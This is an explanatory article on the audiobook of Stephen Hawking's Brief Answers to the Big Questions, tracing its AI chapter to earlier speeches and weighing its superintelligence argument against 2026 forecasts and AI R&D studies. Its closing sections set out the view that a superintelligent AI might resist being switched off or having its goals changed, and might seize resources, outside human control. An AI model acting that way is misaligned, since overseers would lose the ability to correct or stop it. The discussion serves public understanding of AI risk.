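# The Audiobook of Stephen Hawking's Brief Answers to the Big Questions and Its Chapter on Artificial Intelligence

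## What the recording contains and who reads it

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* is the British physicist Stephen Hawking's last book. It came out on 16 October 2018, seven months after his death, along with an unabridged audiobook of just under five hours. The actor Ben Whishaw reads the main text. The book discusses ten questions that people had asked Hawking over the years, and the ninth is "Will artificial intelligence outsmart us?"

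Hawking (1942–2018) was the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge for thirty years and worked there on black holes and the origin of the universe. *A Brief History of Time* (1988) made him one of the best-known scientists in the world. Doctors diagnosed him with motor neurone disease when he was about twenty and gave him two years to live. He lived to 76, was almost completely paralysed by the end, and spoke through a computer he controlled with a few facial muscles.

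Hawking was never an AI researcher, and the chapter is there largely because people asked for his opinion. His 1988 book won him admirers far outside astrophysics who wanted his views on much broader topics, as Millard (2018) reported for the news agency AFP in *Stephen Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions*. His agent, Robert Kirby, told The Bookseller (2018), the trade magazine of British publishing, that the idea for the book came from thousands of such requests. Hawking had also been speaking and writing publicly about AI since 2014.

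### How others finished the book

Hawking began the book in 2017, according to Millard, and had not finished it when he died in March 2018. It is not quite clear how far he had got. Kirby says that Hawking "began writing and collating his responses". John Murray, the British publisher, told The Bookseller only that the book was in discussion when he died and that his Estate then decided to go ahead.

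To fill gaps in the text, the publisher drew on what it called Hawking's "enormous personal archive" of answers he had given in speeches, interviews, essays and articles. His academic colleagues, his family and the Estate then completed the text. Matin Durrani quotes this description in *Stephen Hawking's final book*, his review for Physics World, which appeared on the day of publication.

At the launch at the Science Museum in London on 15 October 2018, Hawking's daughter Lucy, a journalist and novelist who wrote children's books with him, said the aim was to "bring together the most definitive, clearest, most authentic answers that he gave". Demming (2018), in *Posthumously publishing Hawking*, thought this might sound like "a disclaimer for novelty". That seems fair, since Hawking had already given these answers and other people did at least some of the choosing and joining.

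Durrani found the editing so seamless that he could not tell which sentences were new and which came from the archive. This may matter little in the chapter on black holes, but it matters more in the AI chapter, because the field was moving quickly and a warning from 2014 rested on different evidence from one written in 2018. Some of the earlier texts also had co-authors.

The plan for the book, or at least the description of it, changed. John Murray announced a book in four parts, and the third, "Will Technology Save Us or Destroy Us?", would have been the obvious place for AI. Durrani describes the finished book as having ten chapters, each headed by a question.

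### The ten questions

The book blog She Seeks Nonfiction, in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions by Stephen Hawking* (2019), numbers them as follows:

1. Whether God exists
2. How the universe began
3. Whether intelligent beings live anywhere else
4. Whether anyone can predict the future
5. What lies inside a black hole
6. Whether people could travel in time
7. Whether humanity will last on this planet
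8. Whether it should settle on others
9. Whether AI will outsmart us
10. How people can shape what comes next

Millard's list puts some of the earlier questions in a different order, but AI is ninth there too. It follows the chapters on the survival of humanity and leaving the planet, and comes just before the closing chapter on the future. The publishers' descriptions also group AI with questions about humanity's survival. Penguin Random House, the American publisher, lists the development of AI with climate change and nuclear war as "immense challenges". The British description, on Hachette's page for *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, refers more bluntly to "the threat of artificial super-intelligence".

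Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Millard quotes the book as saying that people must make sure computers have "goals aligned with ours", meaning that an AI system's goals agree with what people want from it. Much of the AI chapter is about the possibility of a superintelligent machine without aligned goals.

A listener who wants only this chapter can go straight to it. Durrani complains that many chapters repeat points from earlier ones, but he grants that each therefore stands pretty much on its own. Finding the chapter takes a little patience. The online shop Audiobook Store lists 51 tracks, averaging 5 minutes 43 seconds, with none longer than 9 minutes 52 seconds. The whole recording runs just under five hours, including the pieces at the front and back, so the ten chapters average somewhat less than half an hour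 each, and a typical one must span at least three tracks.

### Editions and running time

Hodder & Stoughton, which like John Murray belongs to the Hachette group, published the audiobook in Britain, and Random House Audio published it in the United States. Penguin Random House Audio's page for *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* gives the length as 292 minutes, which matches the 4 hours 52 minutes in Audible's listing of the Hodder edition. The two editions also have the same readers, so they are presumably the same recording.

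The CDs came out about a month after the downloads. AudioFile's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), a review in an American audiobook magazine, lists four American versions, two for shops and two for libraries under the Books on Tape imprint. The download cost libraries $57 and private buyers $15. The German bookseller Schweitzer dates both the trade and library CDs of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* to 13 November 2018. The date for the British CD comes from iMusic's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, a shop listing that describes the item as a paperback, though QBD's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, from an Australian bookseller, lists the same ISBN as an audio CD.

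| Edition | Publisher | Released | ISBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| British download | Hodder & Stoughton | 16 October 2018 | 9781473696020 |
| British CD | Hodder & Stoughton | 15 November 2018 | 9781529345360 |
| American download | Random House Audio | 16 October 2018 | 9781984844620 |
| American CD, four discs | Random House Audio | 13 November 2018 | 9781984844613 |
| American library download | Books on Tape | 16 October 2018 | 9781984844644 |
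| American library CD, four discs | Books on Tape | 13 November 2018 | 9781984844637 |

Other listed running times range from four hours to five, and most of them are rounded. The library lending service OverDrive gives the most exact times, 4:51:59 for the version that plays in a browser and 4:54:01 for the same recording as MP3 files in four parts.

### Who reads what

According to the American publisher's full credit, also on OverDrive, Whishaw reads the book, Garrick Hagon reads the foreword and Lucy Hawking reads her own afterword. In it, she recalls her father's funeral in Cambridge. Hagon is a London-born actor who has narrated many audiobooks and is best known for playing the pilot Biggs Darklighter in the first *Star Wars* film.

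Some descriptions of the recording nevertheless wrongly present Hagon as its main reader, probably because Hagon comes first alphabetically. Audible's American listing of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* gives the three readers in order of surname: Hagon, Hawking, Whishaw. Complete Book's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, an entry in a trade catalogue, even lists Hagon first among the book's authors, ahead of Stephen Hawking. Two reviewers who listened to the recording single out Whishaw instead. AudioFile's reviewer gives Whishaw the "heavy lifting", and the reviewer in Library Journal's *Brief Answers to Big Questions* mentions no other reader. Two lending libraries also name only Whishaw, in Sacramento Public Library's catalogue record for *Brief answers to the big questions* and Calibre's *Brief Answers To The Big Questions*.

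Hagon's part is harder to establish. In the printed book, two pieces by other people precede Hawking's text. Eddie Redmayne, who won an Oscar for playing Hawking in *The Theory of Everything* (2014), wrote the foreword. Kip Thorne, an American physicist and friend of Hawking's who shared the 2017 Nobel Prize for the discovery of gravitational waves, wrote the introduction. "The foreword read by Garrick Hagon" should therefore mean Redmayne's piece.

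The "foreword" Hagon reads is probably Thorne's introduction. Audible's British listing of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* names Hagon as the foreword's reader and Thorne as its author, so whoever compiled the entry was using "foreword" for what the printed book calls the introduction. AudioFile has "Intro." beside Hagon's name, and the blogger at Weightless State (2019), who listened to the whole recording, reports hearing Thorne's introduction.

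Audible's American listing, however, names Redmayne as the author of the foreword. This is weak evidence that his foreword is on the recording, because the same page reuses the publisher's description of the hardcover, including the mention of his foreword, and his name may have been copied from there. If the British and American editions are the same recording, both listings can be right only if Hagon reads both pieces, which is possible. A track list with titles would show whether the recording includes Redmayne's foreword, but Audiobook Store gives only the number of tracks and their lengths.

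The blog Weightless State names Redmayne as the reader of Thorne's introduction, but the publishers' credits contradict this, and neither AudioFile nor Library Journal mentions him. A publisher would hardly have failed to advertise a reading by an Oscar winner, especially one who had played Hawking. Most likely the blogger knew that Redmayne had contributed to the book, heard an actor who was plainly not Whishaw, and assumed it was Redmayne.

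### Hawking's own voice

Hawking is also on the recording, in the synthetic voice the public knew from his lectures and broadcasts, but he does not read any of the chapters. AudioFile's reviewer mentions "several cameos", and Library Journal's places them between the chapters. The blogger at Weightless State describes a short interview question and Hawking's answer in each gap, and a customer on Audible's American page likewise heard "a snippet of an actual interview" between chapters. A British customer on another Audible page for the book particularly enjoyed the brief passages in Hawking's "own familiar, assisted, voice".

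AudioFile's reviewer also reports that Lucy Hawking introduces each of the big questions, which the other reviewers don't mention. The publishers credit her only with the afterword. The reports of her introductions and of her father's replies may well describe the same few seconds of audio. If she asks the interview questions, one listener could remember her introduction and another his reply. This is a guess, because none of the reviewers describes the exchange closely enough to confirm it.

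Whishaw reads the entire AI chapter. Much of the archive behind the book consisted of speeches Hawking had delivered through his synthesizer, but in the audiobook an actor speaks his first-person passages for him.

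## Hawking's warnings of 2014 to 2017 and how they became the chapter

Most of the AI chapter had appeared elsewhere before the book came out. It is based on a talk Hawking gave in May 2015. The editors, who may have included Hawking himself, added parts of a newspaper article, an open letter, some written answers to the public and two speeches. These texts already overlapped. Four of them include the remark that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence", and a fifth has a close variant.

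In 2022 the publisher reissued the chapter in a small paperback, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, which also covers intelligent life beyond Earth.

### Two warnings in 2014

In May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an opinion piece headlined "Stephen Hawking: *Transcendence* looks at the implications of artificial intelligence". *Transcendence* was a Hollywood film about AI, then in cinemas. The headline named only Hawking, but four scientists signed the article. The others were Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at MIT, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and was the only AI specialist of the four.

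Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote in their article that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the danger, and compared this to merely promising to leave the lights on for aliens who had said they would arrive in a few decades. The chapter repeats all of this, along with the article's timetable of risks, which begins with autonomous weapons, followed by economic upheaval and eventually machines that keep improving their own design. The chapter does not mention Hawking's three co-authors.

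Hawking made his best-known statement on AI that December, in an interview the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He had a new communication system from Intel, with software that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. When the BBC asked about it, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

The chapter leaves out that sentence but includes the rest of the warning. Hawking told the BBC that AI would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The chapter introduces this prediction with "The concern is that", which weakens it slightly.

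### The letter, the talk and the Reddit answers

The 2015 open letter was much calmer and did not mention superintelligence or human extinction. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. Hawking signed it that January, along with many leading figures in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board.

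The chapter repeats two paragraphs of the letter almost word for word, which is why it moves abruptly from snails and science fiction to "statistical and economic notions of rationality". The editors seem to have taken them from Hawking's 2017 Beijing speech, because the virtuous cycle of investment that "takes hold" in the letter "evolves" in both the speech and the chapter.

Hawking gave the talk that frames the chapter in May 2015 at Zeitgeist, a Google conference outside London. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, thought of it as "A Brief History of Intelligence". An unofficial transcript on a blog, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History*, shows that much of the chapter comes from the talk. Hawking discussed DNA and the brains of earthworms, then predicted that computers would overtake people within a century. He ended by describing a race between the power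 of technology and the wisdom with which we use it. A press report in CIO, *Stephen Hawking warns computers will overtake humans within 100 years* (2015), confirms the line about the race and another about aligned goals.

The chapter follows the same order as the talk and has the same closing words, except for a joke about pulling the plug at the end. Much of the talk came from the 2014 article, which Hawking delivered in the first person without naming the other signatories.

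In October 2015 Hawking answered users' questions on Reddit, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) republished his answers about AI. A teacher of the subject had complained that the media made Hawking and Elon Musk sound like believers in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, and he compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric dam. The builder has nothing against ants but floods them anyway. This became perhaps the clearest passage in the chapter.

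The editors kept Hawking's analogy of the flooded anthill but left out his argument for why an AI might harm humans in this way. In another answer, which credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Hawking argued that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire more resources whatever its goal was, because both would help it reach that goal. Humans could then lose resources they need. The chapter also omits Hawking's advice not to trust anyone who claims to know whether human-level AI will arrive in your lifetime.

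The editors muddled Hawking's meaning in one place where they combined the talk with the Reddit answers. In the talk, he said that computers would probably overtake humans, and that "when that happens" we would need to make sure their goals aligned with ours. The editors inserted a Reddit passage between these two statements, about an intelligence explosion that leaves machines further above us in intelligence than we are above snails. "When that happens" now refers to the explosion, so the chapter seems to advise aligning the machines' goals with ours after they have far surpassed us. This is surely an accident, since a few paragraphs later the chapter advises planning ahead.

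### Cambridge and Beijing

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge. In his short speech, transcribed in *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016), he joked that people devote so much effort to history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", and said he was glad the centre would study the future of intelligence instead. He also warned that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. The chapter includes the joke and this warning but omits his fear that AI would provide "new ways for the few to oppress the many".

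Six months later he spoke by video to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing. The Chinese science site Zhishifenzi published the speech in English and Chinese as Hawking's *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017), roughly "Making AI benefit humanity and the home it depends on". The speech was another compilation, combining long stretches of the open letter, much of the Cambridge speech and most of the BBC warning with newer material on European plans for regulating robots. Most of the middle of the chapter comes from this speech, with light corrections.

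The editors also used the question session afterwards. Asked what would drive the next stage in human development, Hawking named AI and quantum computing. He said technology would "permeate every aspect of our society" and advise us on healthcare, work, education and science. The chapter includes all of this but omits what he then added, "But we must make sure we control AI not it us".

A more serious omission concerns the control problem, the question of how people can keep a superintelligent system doing what they want. In Beijing, Hawking said that existing tools were "inadequate to solve this". He named reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and simple utility functions, which score possible outcomes so that a system can choose the best. The chapter has only the milder statement that researchers "must work to create AI that can be controlled", from which a listener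 could easily conclude that they already know how.

The editors may not have meant to soften the message, since they kept Hawking's fear that AI would supersede humans. They cut the remark about existing tools along with the long list of short-term and long-term research questions that it closed. In Beijing, Hawking also repeated his line about the end of the human race, but in a paragraph that soon turned to nuclear weapons, and they cut that paragraph too.

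Several paragraphs towards the end of the chapter, on mega-cities, same-day delivery, digital doubles, smart homes and gene editing, have no counterpart in any of these texts. They have little to do with whether AI will outsmart us. Their style suggests they may have been written as narration for a television programme about future technology, but this is a guess.

The main borrowings are these:

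| Passage in the chapter | Earlier source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computers overtake humans within a century | Zeitgeist talk | Computing power doubles every eighteen months; in the talk, every two years |
| Einstein, snails and the intelligence explosion | Reddit answers | Inserted into the middle of the talk |
| Creating AI may be the last event in human history | 2014 article | Co-authors' names gone |
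| AI redesigns itself and supersedes humans | BBC interview | "The concern is that" added |
| AI research over the last twenty years | 2015 open letter, by way of the Beijing speech | Very little |
| A will in conflict with ours | Cambridge speech | Oppression by the few, another danger in the same passage, left out |
| AI and jobs | 2014 article, by way of the Zeitgeist talk | "Dislocation" became "equality" |
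| Legal status of robots | Beijing speech | Remarks on the next steps in Brussels cut |

### Jobs and equality

The chapter reverses the earlier warning about jobs. In 2014 the four scientists expected AI to bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", referring to *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In the chapter, AI may automate our jobs and bring "both great prosperity and equality". That wording already appears in the Zeitgeist transcript, so the *Brief Answers* editors did not introduce it.

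Five months after the talk, a Reddit user asked Hawking whether machines would cause mass unemployment. In his answer, which Tegmark republished, Hawking said that everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth the machines produced, but that most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He added that the trend so far seemed to be towards the second outcome, "with technology driving ever-increasing inequality".

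Hawking's later statements were no more optimistic. At Cambridge he expected "great disruption to our economy". *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs* (Price, 2016) reports that in December 2016 he warned that automation would decimate middle-class jobs and worsen inequality. In Beijing he spoke of machines that could "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". The editors used his one hopeful statement instead of any of the several gloomy ones, and they left out its condition about sharing.

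"Equality" may be a slip for "inequality". The phrase in the 2014 article paired a good result with a bad one, as "both great prosperity and inequality" would, and "inequality" would also fit what Hawking said on the other occasions. But the transcript and the chapter both have "equality", so any slip was probably already in Hawking's script.

### Whose words they are

In *The hawking of Stephen*, a New Statesman review, Brooks (2018) found it unclear where Hawking's words end and those of his colleagues, family and estate begin. For the AI chapter, this uncertainty predates the book, because Hawking's speeches already contained other people's sentences.

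Several passages in the Beijing speech match the BBC's 2014 report. The BBC had also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". The speech and the chapter attribute this belief to unnamed "others", which is reasonable. But Carpenter had also said that AI might help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us, and in Beijing Hawking presented this point as his own in nearly the same words. The speech's line about machines swiftly destroying millions of jobs was originally the BBC reporter's.

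The phrase "I fear the consequences", which appears in both the speech and the chapter, also follows the reporter's paraphrase of Hawking. This match is weaker evidence, because the paraphrase may be close to what Hawking actually said. Together, though, the matches suggest that whoever drafted the speech had the BBC article to hand.

The chapter's account of the 2015 open letter raises a similar puzzle. It is nearly the same as the account in the Beijing speech and closely matches Wikipedia's article on the letter. According to the chapter, the letter should get researchers to pay more attention to safety and should be "informative but not alarmist". Wikipedia attributes this explanation to Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The chapter continues, "We think it is very important that everybody knows" that AI researchers take these concerns seriously. Wikipedia attributes this remark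 to another computer scientist, Francesca Rossi. The Future of Life Institute lists both as signatories, but neither the speech nor the chapter names them.

Wikipedia's editors probably did not take the remarks from Hawking, because they could not have learned from the speech whom to credit. This does not prove that anyone copied from Wikipedia, since both texts could be based on press coverage of the letter in January 2015.

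Public figures often have help with drafting, and Hawking could write only very slowly, so there would be nothing improper in his having had it. Whether he did matters here mainly because the publisher and his family presented the book as his own authentic answers.

Graham Farmelo's biography *Hawking*, which went on sale in September 2026, draws on archives, letters and diaries, so it may settle who drafted what in the AI texts. The reviews quoted in The Week's *Hawking by Graham Farmelo* don't mention those texts. They do report that Hawking was "scandalously bad" at acknowledging other people's work in physics, but this tells us little about how he or his staff wrote speeches.

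### Autonomous weapons

The chapter's passage on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time, comes almost unchanged from the Zeitgeist talk. Hawking asked where an arms race in these weapons would end, and whether we want them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for criminals and terrorists to buy on the black market. He also recalled the Flash Crash of 2010, in which computerised trading sent American share prices plunging within minutes, and asked what a similar crash would look like in defence.

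In July 2015, two months after the talk, Hawking signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers against autonomous weapons, which also contains the comparison with Kalashnikovs. The letter called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The sentence "The best time to stop the autonomous-weapons arms race is now" was more than three years old when the book came out. The chapter describes the United Nations as debating a treaty, and that debate has been very slow. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still asking governments to start negotiating a binding agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute. They hoped talks would begin that November at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

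### Robots as legal persons

The chapter also discusses a European Parliament proposal to make some robots "electronic persons" and put a kill switch in every design. The proposal appears under "recent developments", though it dates from January 2017. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) reports that the Parliament's legal affairs committee approved the plan by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

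The proposal was mostly about who pays when a robot causes harm. The Green member Julia Reda argued in *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), an AFP report, that somebody must be liable even if nobody can trace a machine's decision back to a person. The committee therefore also wanted compulsory insurance and a fund for accident victims. The chapter omits all of this and makes electronic personhood sound more like a question of whether robots deserve rights.

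The chapter also makes some smaller mistakes. It attributes the hope that robots will remain "in the service of humans" to a parliamentary spokesman, but Robohub attributes it to Mady Delvaux, the member who wrote the report. The chapter also says that the lawyer Lorna Brazell argued "in the report" that whales and gorillas don't have personhood, so there is no need to rush to give it to robots. JOE's *MEPs set to vote on robot kill switches* quotes Brazell as an outside lawyer who was unconvinced by the plan. Someone revised this passage, because the Beijing speech calls Brazell a partner at a law firm and the chapter calls her a consultant, but they didn't correct the mistake about the report.

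In late April 2017 Hawking told his audience what would follow if the European Parliament voted in favour, but it had already done so on 16 February. Its resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider whether the most advanced robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. A study for the Parliament's committee had already called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". The Commission could refuse the Parliament's request but had to give reasons, according to *Do robots have rights?*, an explainer from the law firm CMS.

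Electronic personhood never became EU law. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 did not give them one. The Act does require a form of kill switch for AI systems it classes as high-risk, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar.

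## The chapter's argument about superintelligence and how it stands in 2026

The argument of the AI chapter comes in pieces, with robot law and same-day delivery in between. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. An earthworm's brain works like a computer and differs from ours only in degree, so computers could in principle match or exceed human intelligence.
2. If computing power keeps doubling, computers will probably overtake us within a hundred years.
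3. Once an AI designs AI better than people do, it can keep improving itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion.
4. A superintelligence without aligned goals would be dangerous because it would be good at reaching its goals, even if it bore us no ill will.
5. We might not be able to switch it off.

### Earthworms and computers

Hawking sees "no significant difference" between how a worm's brain works and how a computer computes. He thinks evolution also rules out any qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a human one. He gives no evidence for the first claim, and the second doesn't quite follow, since evolution can produce new abilities in small steps, as it did when birds evolved from animals that could not fly. Later in the chapter, he makes a better case when he points out that no law of physics stops particles from computing better than those in our brains do. This argument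 still assumes that thinking is a kind of computing.

Mark Bishop, a British AI researcher, rejected that assumption in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking's BBC interview. He began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, just as a person who knows no Chinese could by following a rulebook. Bishop then argued that if a robot running a program were conscious, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in his cup of tea.

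His last argument came from the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on black holes. Penrose holds that mathematicians recognise some truths in a way no algorithm could. He relies on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose says a mathematician can still see that the statement is true.

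The Chinese Room and the cup of tea are about what a machine understands or feels, whereas Hawking's argument requires only a machine that can do the work. If a rulebook produced excellent chip designs, they would be excellent whether or not anything had understood them. Penrose's argument is about ability, but it has a well-known gap. The mathematician can be sure of the unproved statement only if she is sure the rules are consistent, and people make mistakes about that too. Mathematics has also suited AI rather well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) lists mathematics and coding as fields where reinforcement learning has brought gains, because a computer can check the answers.

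Bishop concedes, despite his title, that a runaway effect would eventually follow if programs could reproduce all of human thought. He also accepts that AI could threaten humanity's existence without becoming cleverer than us, for instance through autonomous weapons.

This step of the argument holds up fairly well, but it doesn't establish a timeline, because something possible "in principle" may be ten years away or a thousand.

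### A century of Moore's law

Hawking takes his timescale from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every eighteen months, it will double just under 67 times in a century, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰.

In the Zeitgeist talk, computing power doubles every two years, so it doubles only 50 times in a century and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The chapter assumes a hundred thousand times more growth than that but makes the same prediction on the same timescale, so the hundred-year figure can't really have come from the calculation.

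The sum measures only hardware. Yorick Wilks, who spent his career on getting computers to handle language, said in a lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He thought AI had improved through better theories and algorithms and through larger machines, which had made deep learning practical, but not through speed as such. Hardware is necessary, but a forecast of how much of it there will be in 2100 doesn't show whether anyone will know how to make it think.

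Other critics thought the subject premature. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared it to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were coming soon. Robert Hart, who quotes him in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, replies that the case for worrying depends on superintelligence being possible and the stakes being high enough to prepare early, not on when it will arrive. This supports Hawking's advice to plan ahead, but not his hundred-year timeline.

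Hawking was more careful on Reddit, where he said that AI researchers had no consensus about timing. This is technically compatible with the chapter, which says only that superintelligence is "likely" within a century.

Forecasters still disagree about timing, though many now expect an earlier date. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25%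 chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 2047.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Hawking's 100-year window, counted from the book's publication, runs to 2118. A system could meet the panel's definition and still fall well short of superintelligence, so the two predictions aren't quite about the same thing. But such a system would be better than most AI researchers at AI research, which is about the point where the intelligence explosion Hawking describes would start.

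The panel's forecasts may be too slow. It also forecast the "time horizon" of AI models, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests them. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon is longer at 50% success, and Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, traces its rise from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

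### The intelligence explosion

The idea that AI could build better AI comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the relevant passage from his 1965 paper. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

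Hawking writes that Good "realised" this, as though it were a discovery. But knowing that a machine can design a better one doesn't tell you how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Suppose, for example, that an AI system starts with an ability of 100 on an imaginary scale, and its first redesign adds 10. In one case each further gain is half the last, and in the other each is a tenth larger.

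| Redesigns | Ability if each gain is half the last | Ability if each gain is a tenth larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 119 | 161 |
| 10 | 120 | 259 |
| 20 | 120 | 673 |
| 50 | 120 | 11,739 |

*An illustration only. The figures are rounded and do not describe any real system.*

The halving gains never take the system past 120, however many times it redesigns itself. In an intermediate case, where the gains shrink more slowly, as 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on, ability rises forever, but the system needs more than 12,000 redesigns to reach 200. If each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, even the growing gains arrive more and more slowly.

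The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put much the same point into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O/R

In the equation, intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to the effort and skill going into improving it (O) divided by how hard it is to improve (R). An explosion occurs if O grows fast enough to outpace R. Wilks dismissed the equation as decorative because nobody can measure O or R. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes in the danger, also described the growth from reinvesting intelligence in its own improvement as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

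*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, provides some evidence. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had never seen. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

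Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but neither model matched it.

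This was one task, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two other case studies with a similar result. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results.

AI can speed researchers up without replacing them. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight.

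METR also spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, which is another reason not to rely on Moore's law.

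Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. People have drawn very different conclusions from what is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that extrapolating from METR's time horizons gives task lengths 33 times longer than those AI actually handles with 80% success inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google.

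The models' judgment is still much weaker than their coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In Hawking's intelligence explosion, AI improves itself "without human help", but so far people still choose most of the questions and throw out the bad answers. He claimed only that we "may" face such an explosion, which looks much more plausible than it did in 2018. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although we can't tell from one doubling of pace whether later gains will shrink or grow. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing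 control of AI.

### Ants and the hydroelectric dam

Losing control of a superintelligent machine would matter less if its goals matched ours. In Hawking's analogy, a dam built for a "green-energy project" floods an anthill. Most people would approve of the project, but the ants die because its goal doesn't include their survival and because the builder is far more powerful than they are.

The analogy doesn't explain why an AI with a quite different goal would need the resources we depend on. Omohundro's point about survival and resources, from the Reddit answers that Tegmark republished, explains this. Suppose a system's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It predicts that it would make fewer if someone destroyed it or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to gather metal and energy, because they would let it make more. Almost any other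 goal would give it the same reasons. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, "unless explicitly counteracted".

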